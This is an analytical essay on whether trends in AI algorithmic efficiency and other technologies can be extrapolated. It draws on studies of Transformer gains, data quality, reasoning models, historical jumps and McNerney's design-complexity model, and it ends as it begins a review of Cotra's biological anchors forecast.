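For most of the period these studies cover, nobody published a dated forecast of algorithmic efficiency that we can now check. Grace's report described past progress, and Hernandez and Brown declined to extrapolate. Forecasters used their figures anyway, including Ajeya Cotra in the 2020 biological anchors report.

A forecaster in 2013 could have taken the top of Grace's range and assumed that algorithms would improve as fast as hardware. Hernandez and Brown estimate that Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain in hardware from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over the same period, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 4. Measured against Ho and colleagues' rate for language models, about 1,000-fold over seven years, it would have been too low by a factor of about 90. The size of the error therefore depends on which measurement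 we accept as the outcome. Forecasts of chip density are much easier to score, because a transistor per square millimeter meant nearly the same thing in 2025 as it had in 2013.

In December 2025, Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model would score 65 on the index after about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The central estimate was a twentieth of the estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025 that scored just under 66. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied with an estimate of about 3 × 10^23 and a narrower range, from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Shah also expected this target to overstate the kind of progress they both cared about.

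The index had changed by the time the date passed. A gallery of models maintained by the researcher Sebastian Raschka used version 5.0 in November 2026, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A score of 65 on this version is not equivalent to the 65 in Scher and Shah's forecasts, so someone would have to run 2026's small models on the 2025 tests to settle them.

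## Whether algorithmic efficiency rises smoothly or in jumps

An average gain of 3 times a year can arise in very different ways. Six gains of 1.2-fold, one every two months, multiply to 3. A single tenfold gain every 2.1 years gives the same average. Suppose all gains are the same size and arrive at random, and the forecaster knows their average rate exactly. The typical error is then:

typical error, in years of progress = √(horizon in years × average wait between gains in years)

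For a ten-year forecast, this is 1.3 years with the small gains and 4.6 years with the tenfold gains. Yearly rates alone do not show which case applies.

### Classical algorithms

Textbook algorithms have the clearest record, because mathematicians can count the steps each one takes. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families. A family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

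The average algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of families improved little or not at all, in some cases because the existing algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an algorithm whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

One such problem is arranging records so that a computer can find any of them with the fewest comparisons. Checking every arrangement takes exponentially many steps. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose steps grow with the cube of the number of records, and Hu and Tucker published a much faster one. Fifty years later, nobody had found an exact method whose steps grow more slowly. A forecaster in 1970 had no trend to extend, and extending the progress of 1971 would have produced wrong forecasts for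 the next fifty years.

How much an improvement helps also depends on the size of the problem. In the family of algorithms that find the closest match to an item, the best is 15 times faster than the first on 100 items and about 4 million times faster on 100 million. The median family improved 6% a year on problems of size one thousand and 28% a year on problems of size one billion.

Classical algorithms have improved in rare large steps, but this doesn't show that AI software does too. Classical algorithms have to give exact answers, while language models don't. Training a language model also combines many algorithms, so a breakthrough in one matters less.

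### Adding up the gains one by one

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain for language models comes from a formula that assumes steady exponential progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead tested individual inventions and measured each one's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to match the older method. This gain can differ between small and large training runs.

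The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a system with an older version and measure the effect. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. An older way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range multiplied the computation needed by 1.87. An older rule for adjusting the network during training multiplied it by 1.67, and an older way of marking word order multiplied it by 1.44. Other changes multiplied it by less than 1.2.

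If all the separate gains are multiplied together, including the one from the switch to Transformers, a modern Transformer should need 21.7 times less computation than the older type of network. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, it needed 7.9 times less. Their ablations put an old component into a modern model, which makes the component look worse than it was because the parts around it no longer fit. Multiplying published gains therefore probably overestimates total progress, though by how much is less certain. For the four changes made to the Transformer itself, the separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold, and the measured gain was either 1.33-fold or 2.7-fold, depending on how the researchers read it off the training curves.

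For improvements they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The total, including the improvements they did test, was about 76-fold, or roughly 1/290 of 22,000-fold.

### Transformers and their predecessors

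The missing factor may come from scale. Before Transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time and carry a running memory forward. The standard kind was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A ÷ (computation)^α

The gap between the loss and its floor of 1.9 shrinks as a power of training computation, with an exponent α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. If a Transformer's training computation increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24, to match its loss. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computation. It was 7.9-fold at about 10^15 FLOP, so seven more tenfold increases would bring it to roughly 4,000-fold.

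Gundlach and colleagues' fuller calculation gives 3,360-fold for 2023, when they put the typical training budget at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The rebalancing corrected a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers with ten times more computation to make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found it was better to make the model about 2.8 times larger and use 3.5 times more text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the computation needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at 2023 scale and about 46 at 10^25 FLOP.

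### How one improvement looks like many

Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers once, never improved their algorithms again, and trained each new model on ten times as much computation as the last. An LSTM would need 24 times as much computation to match each new model as to match the previous one. A researcher who divided out the tenfold increase would find an unexplained 2.4-fold gain with every new model and would record it as steady algorithmic improvement.

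The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. For one series of mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency rose 63% a year measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the gain stayed at 2-fold, with no growth. The estimate of 6-fold growth a year from linked benchmarks has the same weakness, because Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale and left testing that assumption to future work.

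The measured gains would have been much smaller if budgets had not grown. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they credit to Moore's law over a decade.

Large compute budgets also help researchers find improvements. A test of Kaplan's advice at 10^20 FLOP would hardly have revealed the mistake. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that more computation makes such improvements hard to miss. With the computation available today, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

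### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. In its review of the subject, Epoch AI objects that an early version of the paper extended these results to 10^23 FLOP, an extrapolation it calls heroic. That version put the total gain above 20,000-fold. The 2026 revision stops at 2023 budgets and gives a gain of 3,360-fold, but it still extrapolates across at least four orders of magnitude.

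Small errors in the exponents change the total greatly over that distance. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still pass through the measured values at 10^16 FLOP. Better training settings for LSTMs might also shrink the measured gap between the two architectures, since researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs.

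Other errors run in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts models a fixed 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, which also grew with computation. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, scale matters even more than the table suggests.

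The experiments also left out post-training and did not test differences in data. They are good evidence that scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured trend, but they can't show what share of all software progress came from those improvements.

### Better data

Another explanation for the measured gains is that developers learned to train on better text. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this accounts for most of them. GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter text heavily, pay experts to write it and have other models generate it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. It also notes that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, has a fairly similar design but would be about a million times more efficient if efficiency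 had really risen tenfold a year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

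Those two gains multiply to 44-fold. But Patel and Han also report a gain of 1.57 times a year for the newest recipe and data together, which is only about 15-fold over six years. The gains overlap, as they do in the ablations. Patel and Han write that data and recipes contribute mostly independently, which is true of the benchmark scores but not of the computation saved.

Data quality may matter less in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to learn almost anything useful. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the data helped small training runs but hurt large ones. Training on educational web pages may also raise benchmark scores simply because the pages resemble the test questions.

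Patel and Han's analysis doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues', because it starts in 2019, after the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict one fixed collection of text, which hides any gain from better data. Scale dependence can't explain everything, because according to Epoch AI, capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason.

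*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) took the opposite approach and held both data and scale fixed. It used records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Comparing these records with GPT-2's original training gives an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or 30-fold in total. Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same rate at a similar scale, 1.58 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

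The two estimates match partly by luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the scaling experiments imply a 2.9-fold gain. Some speedrun tricks also work only on small models. Still, 1.6 times a year is a reasonable estimate of the gain from new algorithms alone at small scale. Gundlach thinks that including better data, and better use of it, would raise the rate to about 2.2 times a year.

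### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning training was the largest recent change in how developers train language models, so it is a good test of whether algorithmic gains come in jumps.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the gain as the extra pretraining computation an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's benchmark scores. The estimates use a curve linking pretraining computation to scores for OpenAI's GPT models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times more computation. The gain was also around tenfold on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain. Reasoning training probably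 added less than 20% to the computation used.

Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times more text when it reasoned at length. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the model's gain, in orders of magnitude, to the extra text and the rest to better training.

The gain also depended on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Fiction writing hardly improved either. Developers can easily check a mathematics answer and reward the model for getting it right, but scoring a story is much harder.

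To test whether the long-run trend had changed, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each kind predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

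A forecaster who extended the old trend would have done badly. The best ordinary models gained 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table extends that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led with 130 points in June 2024.

| Date | Leading model | Old trend | Actual score | Ahead of the trend, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 131.4 | 136.6 | 0.9 |
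| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 136.8 | 150.0 | 2.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 141.8 | 162.5 | 3.4 |

In June 2026 the forecast was 21 points too low. Reasoning models caused an immediate jump of about 5 points, and the rest of the gap built up because the new trend was steeper, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Raising the old trend line by 5 points without changing its slope would still have left the forecast far too low.

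The timing is less clear than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on the same index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast before September 2024 that gave both a date and a size for this change, but its size was not extraordinary. In a 2023 study cited in Epoch AI's review, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. A reader of that study could have expected another gain of about tenfold at some point, but could not have predicted from it when the gain would come or that the pace would change afterward.

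Reasoning training may depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward its successes, and Forethought cites studies in which small models stopped improving much sooner than large ones. If so, growth in computation helped determine when the method began to work. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from Transformers changes with scale, but no one has done the same for reasoning training.

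### The case for smoothness

Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to save computation, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Because several companies are searching at once, these gains should partly average out into smoother progress, as long as ideas spread between the companies.

The NanoGPT speedrun fits this picture less well. In its larger version, most records improved on the previous one by a modest factor, but most of the total gain came in essentially one step, when contestants scaled up inventions from the smaller version. Gundlach takes this as support for the view that a few great algorithms drive progress.

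It is also unclear how much small gains add up to in the largest models. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that changes to the core training method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. Byrnes suspects that larger estimates count some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, loses efficiency in connecting them and then recovers it, its engineers may record the recovery as a software gain, even though it only lets the company use the chips as planned. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many recent inventions that Byrnes left out, including a training rule called Muon that roughly doubles efficiency by itself. The reply also finds a gain of more than tenfold on a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage,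 without using synthetic data or copying a larger model. Byrnes admits to never having trained a language model. Amodei runs a company that trains them, but Amodei's figures come without data that outsiders can check.

Benchmark records also look fairly regular. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The steps between successive leaders have become smaller.

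After the break in 2024, extrapolation worked again. The index rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150.0 for GPT-5, a rate of 14.8 points a year. Extending that rate in August 2025 would have produced a forecast of about 166 points for mid-September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month.

The index measures what the best models can do, which reflects growth in computation as well as better algorithms, so it can rise steadily even if algorithms improve unevenly. Its steady rise since 2024 is still useful for forecasting a year or two ahead. It is much less useful for forecasting ten years ahead, because another change as large as reasoning models would not be surprising in that time.

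## What makes an input trend extrapolable

The same chip makers raised transistor counts and clock speeds for decades, but extrapolation worked for transistor counts and failed for clock speeds. Eight features might explain differences like this one. Extrapolation may work better when progress comes from many small, independent gains and engineers have several rival routes to the next gain, so that one can fail without stopping progress. It may also help if money and effort grow steadily, companies in the industry share a schedule, and production is large and growing. Extrapolation may also be more reliable when the trend is far from a physical or financial limit, the unit of measurement keeps its meaning, and the measurement covers a whole family of methods instead of just one.

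The table rates each input as it stood when forecasters made the forecast.

| Input and date of forecast | Many small gains | Fixed meaning | Rival routes | Growing money | Shared schedule | Large production | Far from a limit | Whole family | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Clock speed, 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Poor |
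| Computing per dollar, 1998 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2007 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | From 2008 | Poor |
| Largest training runs, 2018 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Poor |
| Brain scans of living people, 2005 | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes | Poor |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes, 2011 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | Good |
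| Algorithmic efficiency, 2020s | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Yes | None to score |

Several ratings are debatable. The limit on training runs was financial, because no company could have kept raising its spending as fast as the 2018 trend required. The neuron forecast counts as good because the predicted number was fairly close, although the date was far off. The rating for computing is based on Moravec's forecast rather than Kurzweil's, which failed.

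### The arithmetic of many small gains

Suppose an input's progress over ten years is the sum of separate gains, measured in orders of magnitude so that they add. Suppose also that the gains are equal in size and arrive independently at random, and that the forecaster expects N of them. The actual number will typically differ from N by about √N, so the uncertainty relative to the expected total is about 1/√N.

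The uncertainty in how many gains arrive is 10% when 100 are expected and about 70% when two are expected. For a forecast 1,000-fold improvement, the typical range is 500-fold to 2,000-fold with 100 expected gains, but 8-fold to 130,000-fold with two. With two expected gains, there is also a 14% chance that none arrives.

A few very large gains remove most of the forecasting benefit of having many small ones. A forecaster can estimate the relative uncertainty in total progress by squaring each gain's expected share, adding the squares and taking the square root. If 100 equal small gains supply half of the expected progress and one large gain supplies the other half, the uncertainty is √(0.5² + 100 × 0.005²), or about 50%. Four equal gains would give the same uncertainty, although the forecaster expects 101 gains.

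Software for language models may be an even more extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one change supplied 72% of the progress up to 2023 and another supplied 16%. Even if the rest came from countless tiny gains, the uncertainty would be about 74%, as large as if all the progress had come from fewer than two equal gains. The measured trend still looked smooth, so a curve's smoothness is a poor guide to how many inventions produced it.

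Farmer and Lafond's cost records allow a rough estimate of N, the effective number of equal gains a hardware technology receives per decade. If a cost falls by μ a year on a logarithmic scale, with a yearly volatility of K, it falls by 10μ over ten years, with a typical deviation of K√10. Setting the ratio of the deviation to the fall equal to 1/√N gives N = 10 × (μ/K)². Transistors then behave as if they received about 43 equal gains per decade, hard disks 33, memory chips 14, DNA sequencing 10, solar modules 4 and aluminum less than one.

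These counts are probably too low, since shortages and price swings also add to volatility. They also cover only past gains, and extrapolation assumes that similar gains will continue. DNA sequencing's count of 10 did not help a forecaster in 2012, because the centers had already made their one-time switch to new machines.

### Why some designs improve in steps

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) try to explain the number and size of gains from the way a product is put together. Their model treats a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, and repeats four steps:

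1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the other components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw new random costs for the whole group.
4. Keep the change only if the group as a whole becomes cheaper.

Suppose each new design gives the components it changes random costs between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and every component now costs 0.1. If a component affects nothing else, about 1 new design in 10 will be cheaper. If changing one component also changes two others, the three new costs must total less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 220. After costs have fallen another tenfold, the chances are 1 in 100 for the independent component and about 1 in 220,000 for the group of three.

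Cost in this model eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts, with an exponent of 1/(γd), where d is the number of components that each change affects and γ measures how hard a single component is to improve. If γ is 1, cutting cost tenfold takes 10 times as many attempts when d is 1 and 1,000 times as many when d is 3. At d = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 21%, close to the 20% that studies of experience curves often report. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

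Interdependence alone makes progress slow but not erratic. Progress becomes erratic when some components are much harder to improve than the rest. The easy ones become cheap, and the hardest one then dominates the total cost. It seldom improves, but when it does, the total cost drops sharply. McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of each of three seven-component designs. In the design where four components tied for hardest, costs fell fairly steadily because gains in the four averaged out. In the design with a single hardest component, costs fell in irregular steps. The number of components tied for hardest thus plays much the same role as N in the 1/√N rule.

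The model is a simplification in which engineers try changes at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts, and work with fixed links between components. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real improvements often come from rearranging those links. DNA sequencing improved this way when it moved millions of separate reactions onto one surface.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction about speed on 27 areas of technology, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. In patents from each area, they counted six words that tend to signal conflicts between parts of a design. One such conflict, described in a patent, is that fluid leaking from a capacitor could ruin nearby components. Areas with fewer of these words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of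 the count.

A correlation of 0.56 explains about a third of the variation, which is respectable for such an indirect measure. But a word like "problem" can also describe something unrelated, such as a slow scanner. The study tested only how fast technologies improve. The claim that a few bottlenecks make progress erratic matters more to a forecaster, but it still rests mainly on the simulations.

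### What preceded historical jumps

The *Discontinuous progress investigation* by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It compared each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier ones and expressed the difference in years. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

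Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events, but judged that only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from the earlier trend. On average, jumps of that kind supplied 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in the trends that had any. If a forecaster expects one jump to supply 38% of the progress, the uncertainty is at least 38%, however smooth the rest may be.

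AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its percentages are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate. Farmer and Lafond's data have the opposite bias, because they dropped technologies that weren't clearly improving. They found that trends sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. The trend for an ordinary technology is probably more likely to break than those in Farmer and Lafond's data and less likely than those in AI Impacts' sample.

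The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) have several different causes. Nuclear weapons came from newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer thought this was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years.

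Other jumps happened when a fast-improving method crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster every year after 1903, but none could fly across the Atlantic until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be launched at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the previous record, set by a plane, was 288 knots. Anyone who plotted the range of rockets could have seen this jump coming. Reasoning training for language models may have had a threshold too.

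Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that faster progress usually came before a major advance, and that experts disagreed about what would work until shortly before it happened. Steamships cut the time to cross the Atlantic by a factor of four during roughly the same century in which the first telegraph cable and the first aircraft crossed it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. These patterns are not much use as warnings, because Korzekwa started from famous advances and looked backward, without counting the periods of fast progress and expert disagreement that led to nothing. Korzekwa also gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

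Counting jumps also misses changes in growth rate, which can cause larger forecast errors. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in telecommunications, measured as bandwidth times distance, but Korzekwa notes that this measure doubled every 6 years before optical fiber and every 2 years afterward. Extrapolating the old rate would have given a figure about 100 times too low after 20 years. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models followed this pattern in 2024, with an immediate gain and then a steeper trend.

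Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look rarer in fast trends. Explosives improved only about fourfold in the thousand years before nuclear weapons, so almost any real advance would have counted as centuries of progress. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, a sudden tenfold gain equals only 2.1 years of progress, and a ten-year jump would require a gain of about 59,000-fold. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI Impacts' record of chess programs is therefore only mildly reassuring. Its finding that AlexNet was not such a jump is even weaker evidence, since the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

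### Features that did not hold up

A shared roadmap does little to make a trend predictable. Transistor counts followed their trend long before the first roadmap, while clock speed and memory capacity missed their roadmap targets. A roadmap can help suppliers prepare, but they can't meet its targets if nobody has found a method for doing so.

Large production volume does not make a trend extrapolable either. The output of the sequencing centers rose sharply after 2007, but extrapolation from 2012 still failed. Coal is the oldest counterexample, because the world has mined enormous amounts of it without any lasting fall in its price.

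Past growth in spending is a weak sign that a trend will continue. The transistor trend depended on growing research budgets, but spending on clock speed and the largest training runs was also growing, and forecasts of both failed. Sequencing costs fell fastest while sequencing centers' budgets were roughly flat, although the makers of the new machines were spending their own money. It is more useful to work out what the trend would cost in ten years and ask who would pay.

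A fixed unit of measurement makes forecasts easier to check, but it does not make the trend more likely to continue. A gigahertz meant the same thing in 2014 as in 1994. Forecasts are harder to check when the meaning of the unit shifts, as it does in Kurzweil's chart of brain scanning and the estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

Measuring a whole family of methods made some trends easier to extrapolate. In 2007 the DNA cost curve covered only the old method, so it missed the coming change. Clock speed was also a narrow measure, since raising it is only one way to make a computer faster, and performance per dollar kept rising after clock speed stalled.

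A broad measure can be more erratic than a narrow one. Four of the ten largest jumps came from AI Impacts' three trends for crossing the Atlantic, which combined ships with aircraft, missiles or telegraph cables. A forecaster who looked only at the record would have seen ships getting gradually faster. It is better to also track each method separately, including those still far behind, and estimate when one might overtake the leader.

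### Rival routes

Rival routes help most when their gains add up, as they did for chip density. Four routes with two expected gains each provide eight expected gains in total, which reduces the uncertainty from about 70% for one route to about 35% for all four.

The benefit is smaller when the routes compete. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets, including batteries and display screens. Their model of performance as steps separated by waits predicted later performance better than smooth curves, including an exponential version of Moore's law. Technologies that faced more rivals improved in smaller steps, but with longer waits between them.

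The relative uncertainty of a forecast depends on the number of steps rather than their size. Longer waits between steps mean fewer steps, so each technology becomes harder to forecast. Customers can switch to whichever technology is ahead, which is another reason to measure the whole market. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with many past steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter waits afterward, which supports using the number of past steps as a rough guide to the future.

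Having several competing methods mainly reduces the risk that a technology falls short of its forecast, because progress is less likely to stop. It also makes progress more likely to exceed the forecast. In 2007, several new DNA sequencing methods were in development, and one of them made the extrapolation far too pessimistic.

### Why clock speed failed anyway

In 2001, clock speed had five of the eight features, yet it later fell far short of its forecast. It had risen through many small improvements, its unit was fixed, research budgets were growing, and the industry had a roadmap and sold chips in huge numbers. That year's roadmap, in a table that Kahng (2002) reproduced, forecast a rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007, or about 26% a year. No Intel desktop processor had reached 6.7 gigahertz by 2024.

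The many gains all depended on keeping heat down, so they were not independent. When voltages stopped falling, nearly every way of raising clock speed began to produce too much heat at the same time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the limit on single-processor performance.

The 1/√N rule badly understates uncertainty when gains have a common cause. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 small gains in a decade, but there is a 20% chance that a shared obstacle stops all progress halfway through. The expected number of gains falls to 90, and the uncertainty rises from 10% to about 25%. Dividing the same progress into a million tiny gains would only reduce the uncertainty to about 22%, because almost all of it comes from the obstacle.

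Heat also links the parts of a chip in the way McNerney and colleagues' model describes, since each transistor warms its neighbors. Basnet and Magee summarize an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that chip designers can keep components largely independent because chips process information at very low power. Engines and other high-power machines have side effects that designers can't avoid. By the early 2000s, a fast processor used more than 100 watts, which probably made it more like an engine in this respect.

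By 2001, engineers had published warnings that heat would limit clock speed, so a forecaster could have known about this weakness. But similar warnings about transistor density turned out to be wrong. The most useful check is whether a single limit would block every known way to keep improving, as heat did for clock speed but nothing did for density.

### A ranking, and how little supports it

Distance from a limit that blocks every route is the best of the eight features, closely followed by having several routes whose gains add up. The number of independent gains ranks third. It has the clearest mathematics, but forecasters can easily mistake gains with a common cause for independent ones. Funding that can keep growing ranks fourth. A fixed unit and a broad measure come next; they help forecasters notice trouble but don't prevent it. Production and shared schedules rank last.

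The evidence for this ranking is thin. In the table, distance from a limit agrees with the outcome in six of the seven rows that have a score. If all eight features were irrelevant and each rating were a coin flip, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one feature would agree with six or more of the seven outcomes. If the neuron forecast counted as poor because its date was so far off, the best feature would agree in only five rows.

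The rows are not independent either. Three of the seven are about computer chips, and a fourth, on training runs, depends on them. The raters also knew how each trend turned out, and a limit is much easier to recognize after a trend has hit it. A fairer test would cover dozens of technologies, with raters who saw only documents from before each forecast and did not know the outcome.

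## The biological anchors forecast of AI arrival

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast multiplied together inputs that included computing prices, which had decades of data behind them, and algorithmic efficiency, for which the data came mostly from one study of image recognition. Its median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, according to Scott Alexander's post-mortem of the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

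Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, requested the report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It forecasts when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast combines estimates of how much computation the training would need with 2020 algorithms and how quickly developers could close the gap between that amount and what they could afford.

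### How much computation it would take

Nobody had trained a model with general intelligence, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that such intelligence is possible and estimated the computation that had gone into "training" it. This computation can be counted in several ways, so the report uses six hypotheses.

The lifetime hypothesis is based on the computation one person's brain performs while learning. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so over the first 32 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds, it performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of about 1,000, then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because if those were enough, one of them would probably have built a transformative model. The result was about 10^28 FLOP.

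The evolution hypothesis counts every animal brain since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41. (Alexander's post-mortem gives 10^45, which is a mistake.)

Three more hypotheses describe a neural network that runs at about ten times the brain's speed, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. From the way data needs had grown with the size of earlier networks, its training would take roughly 10^14 examples, so:

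training computation = 10^16 × H × 10^14 = H × 10^30 FLOP

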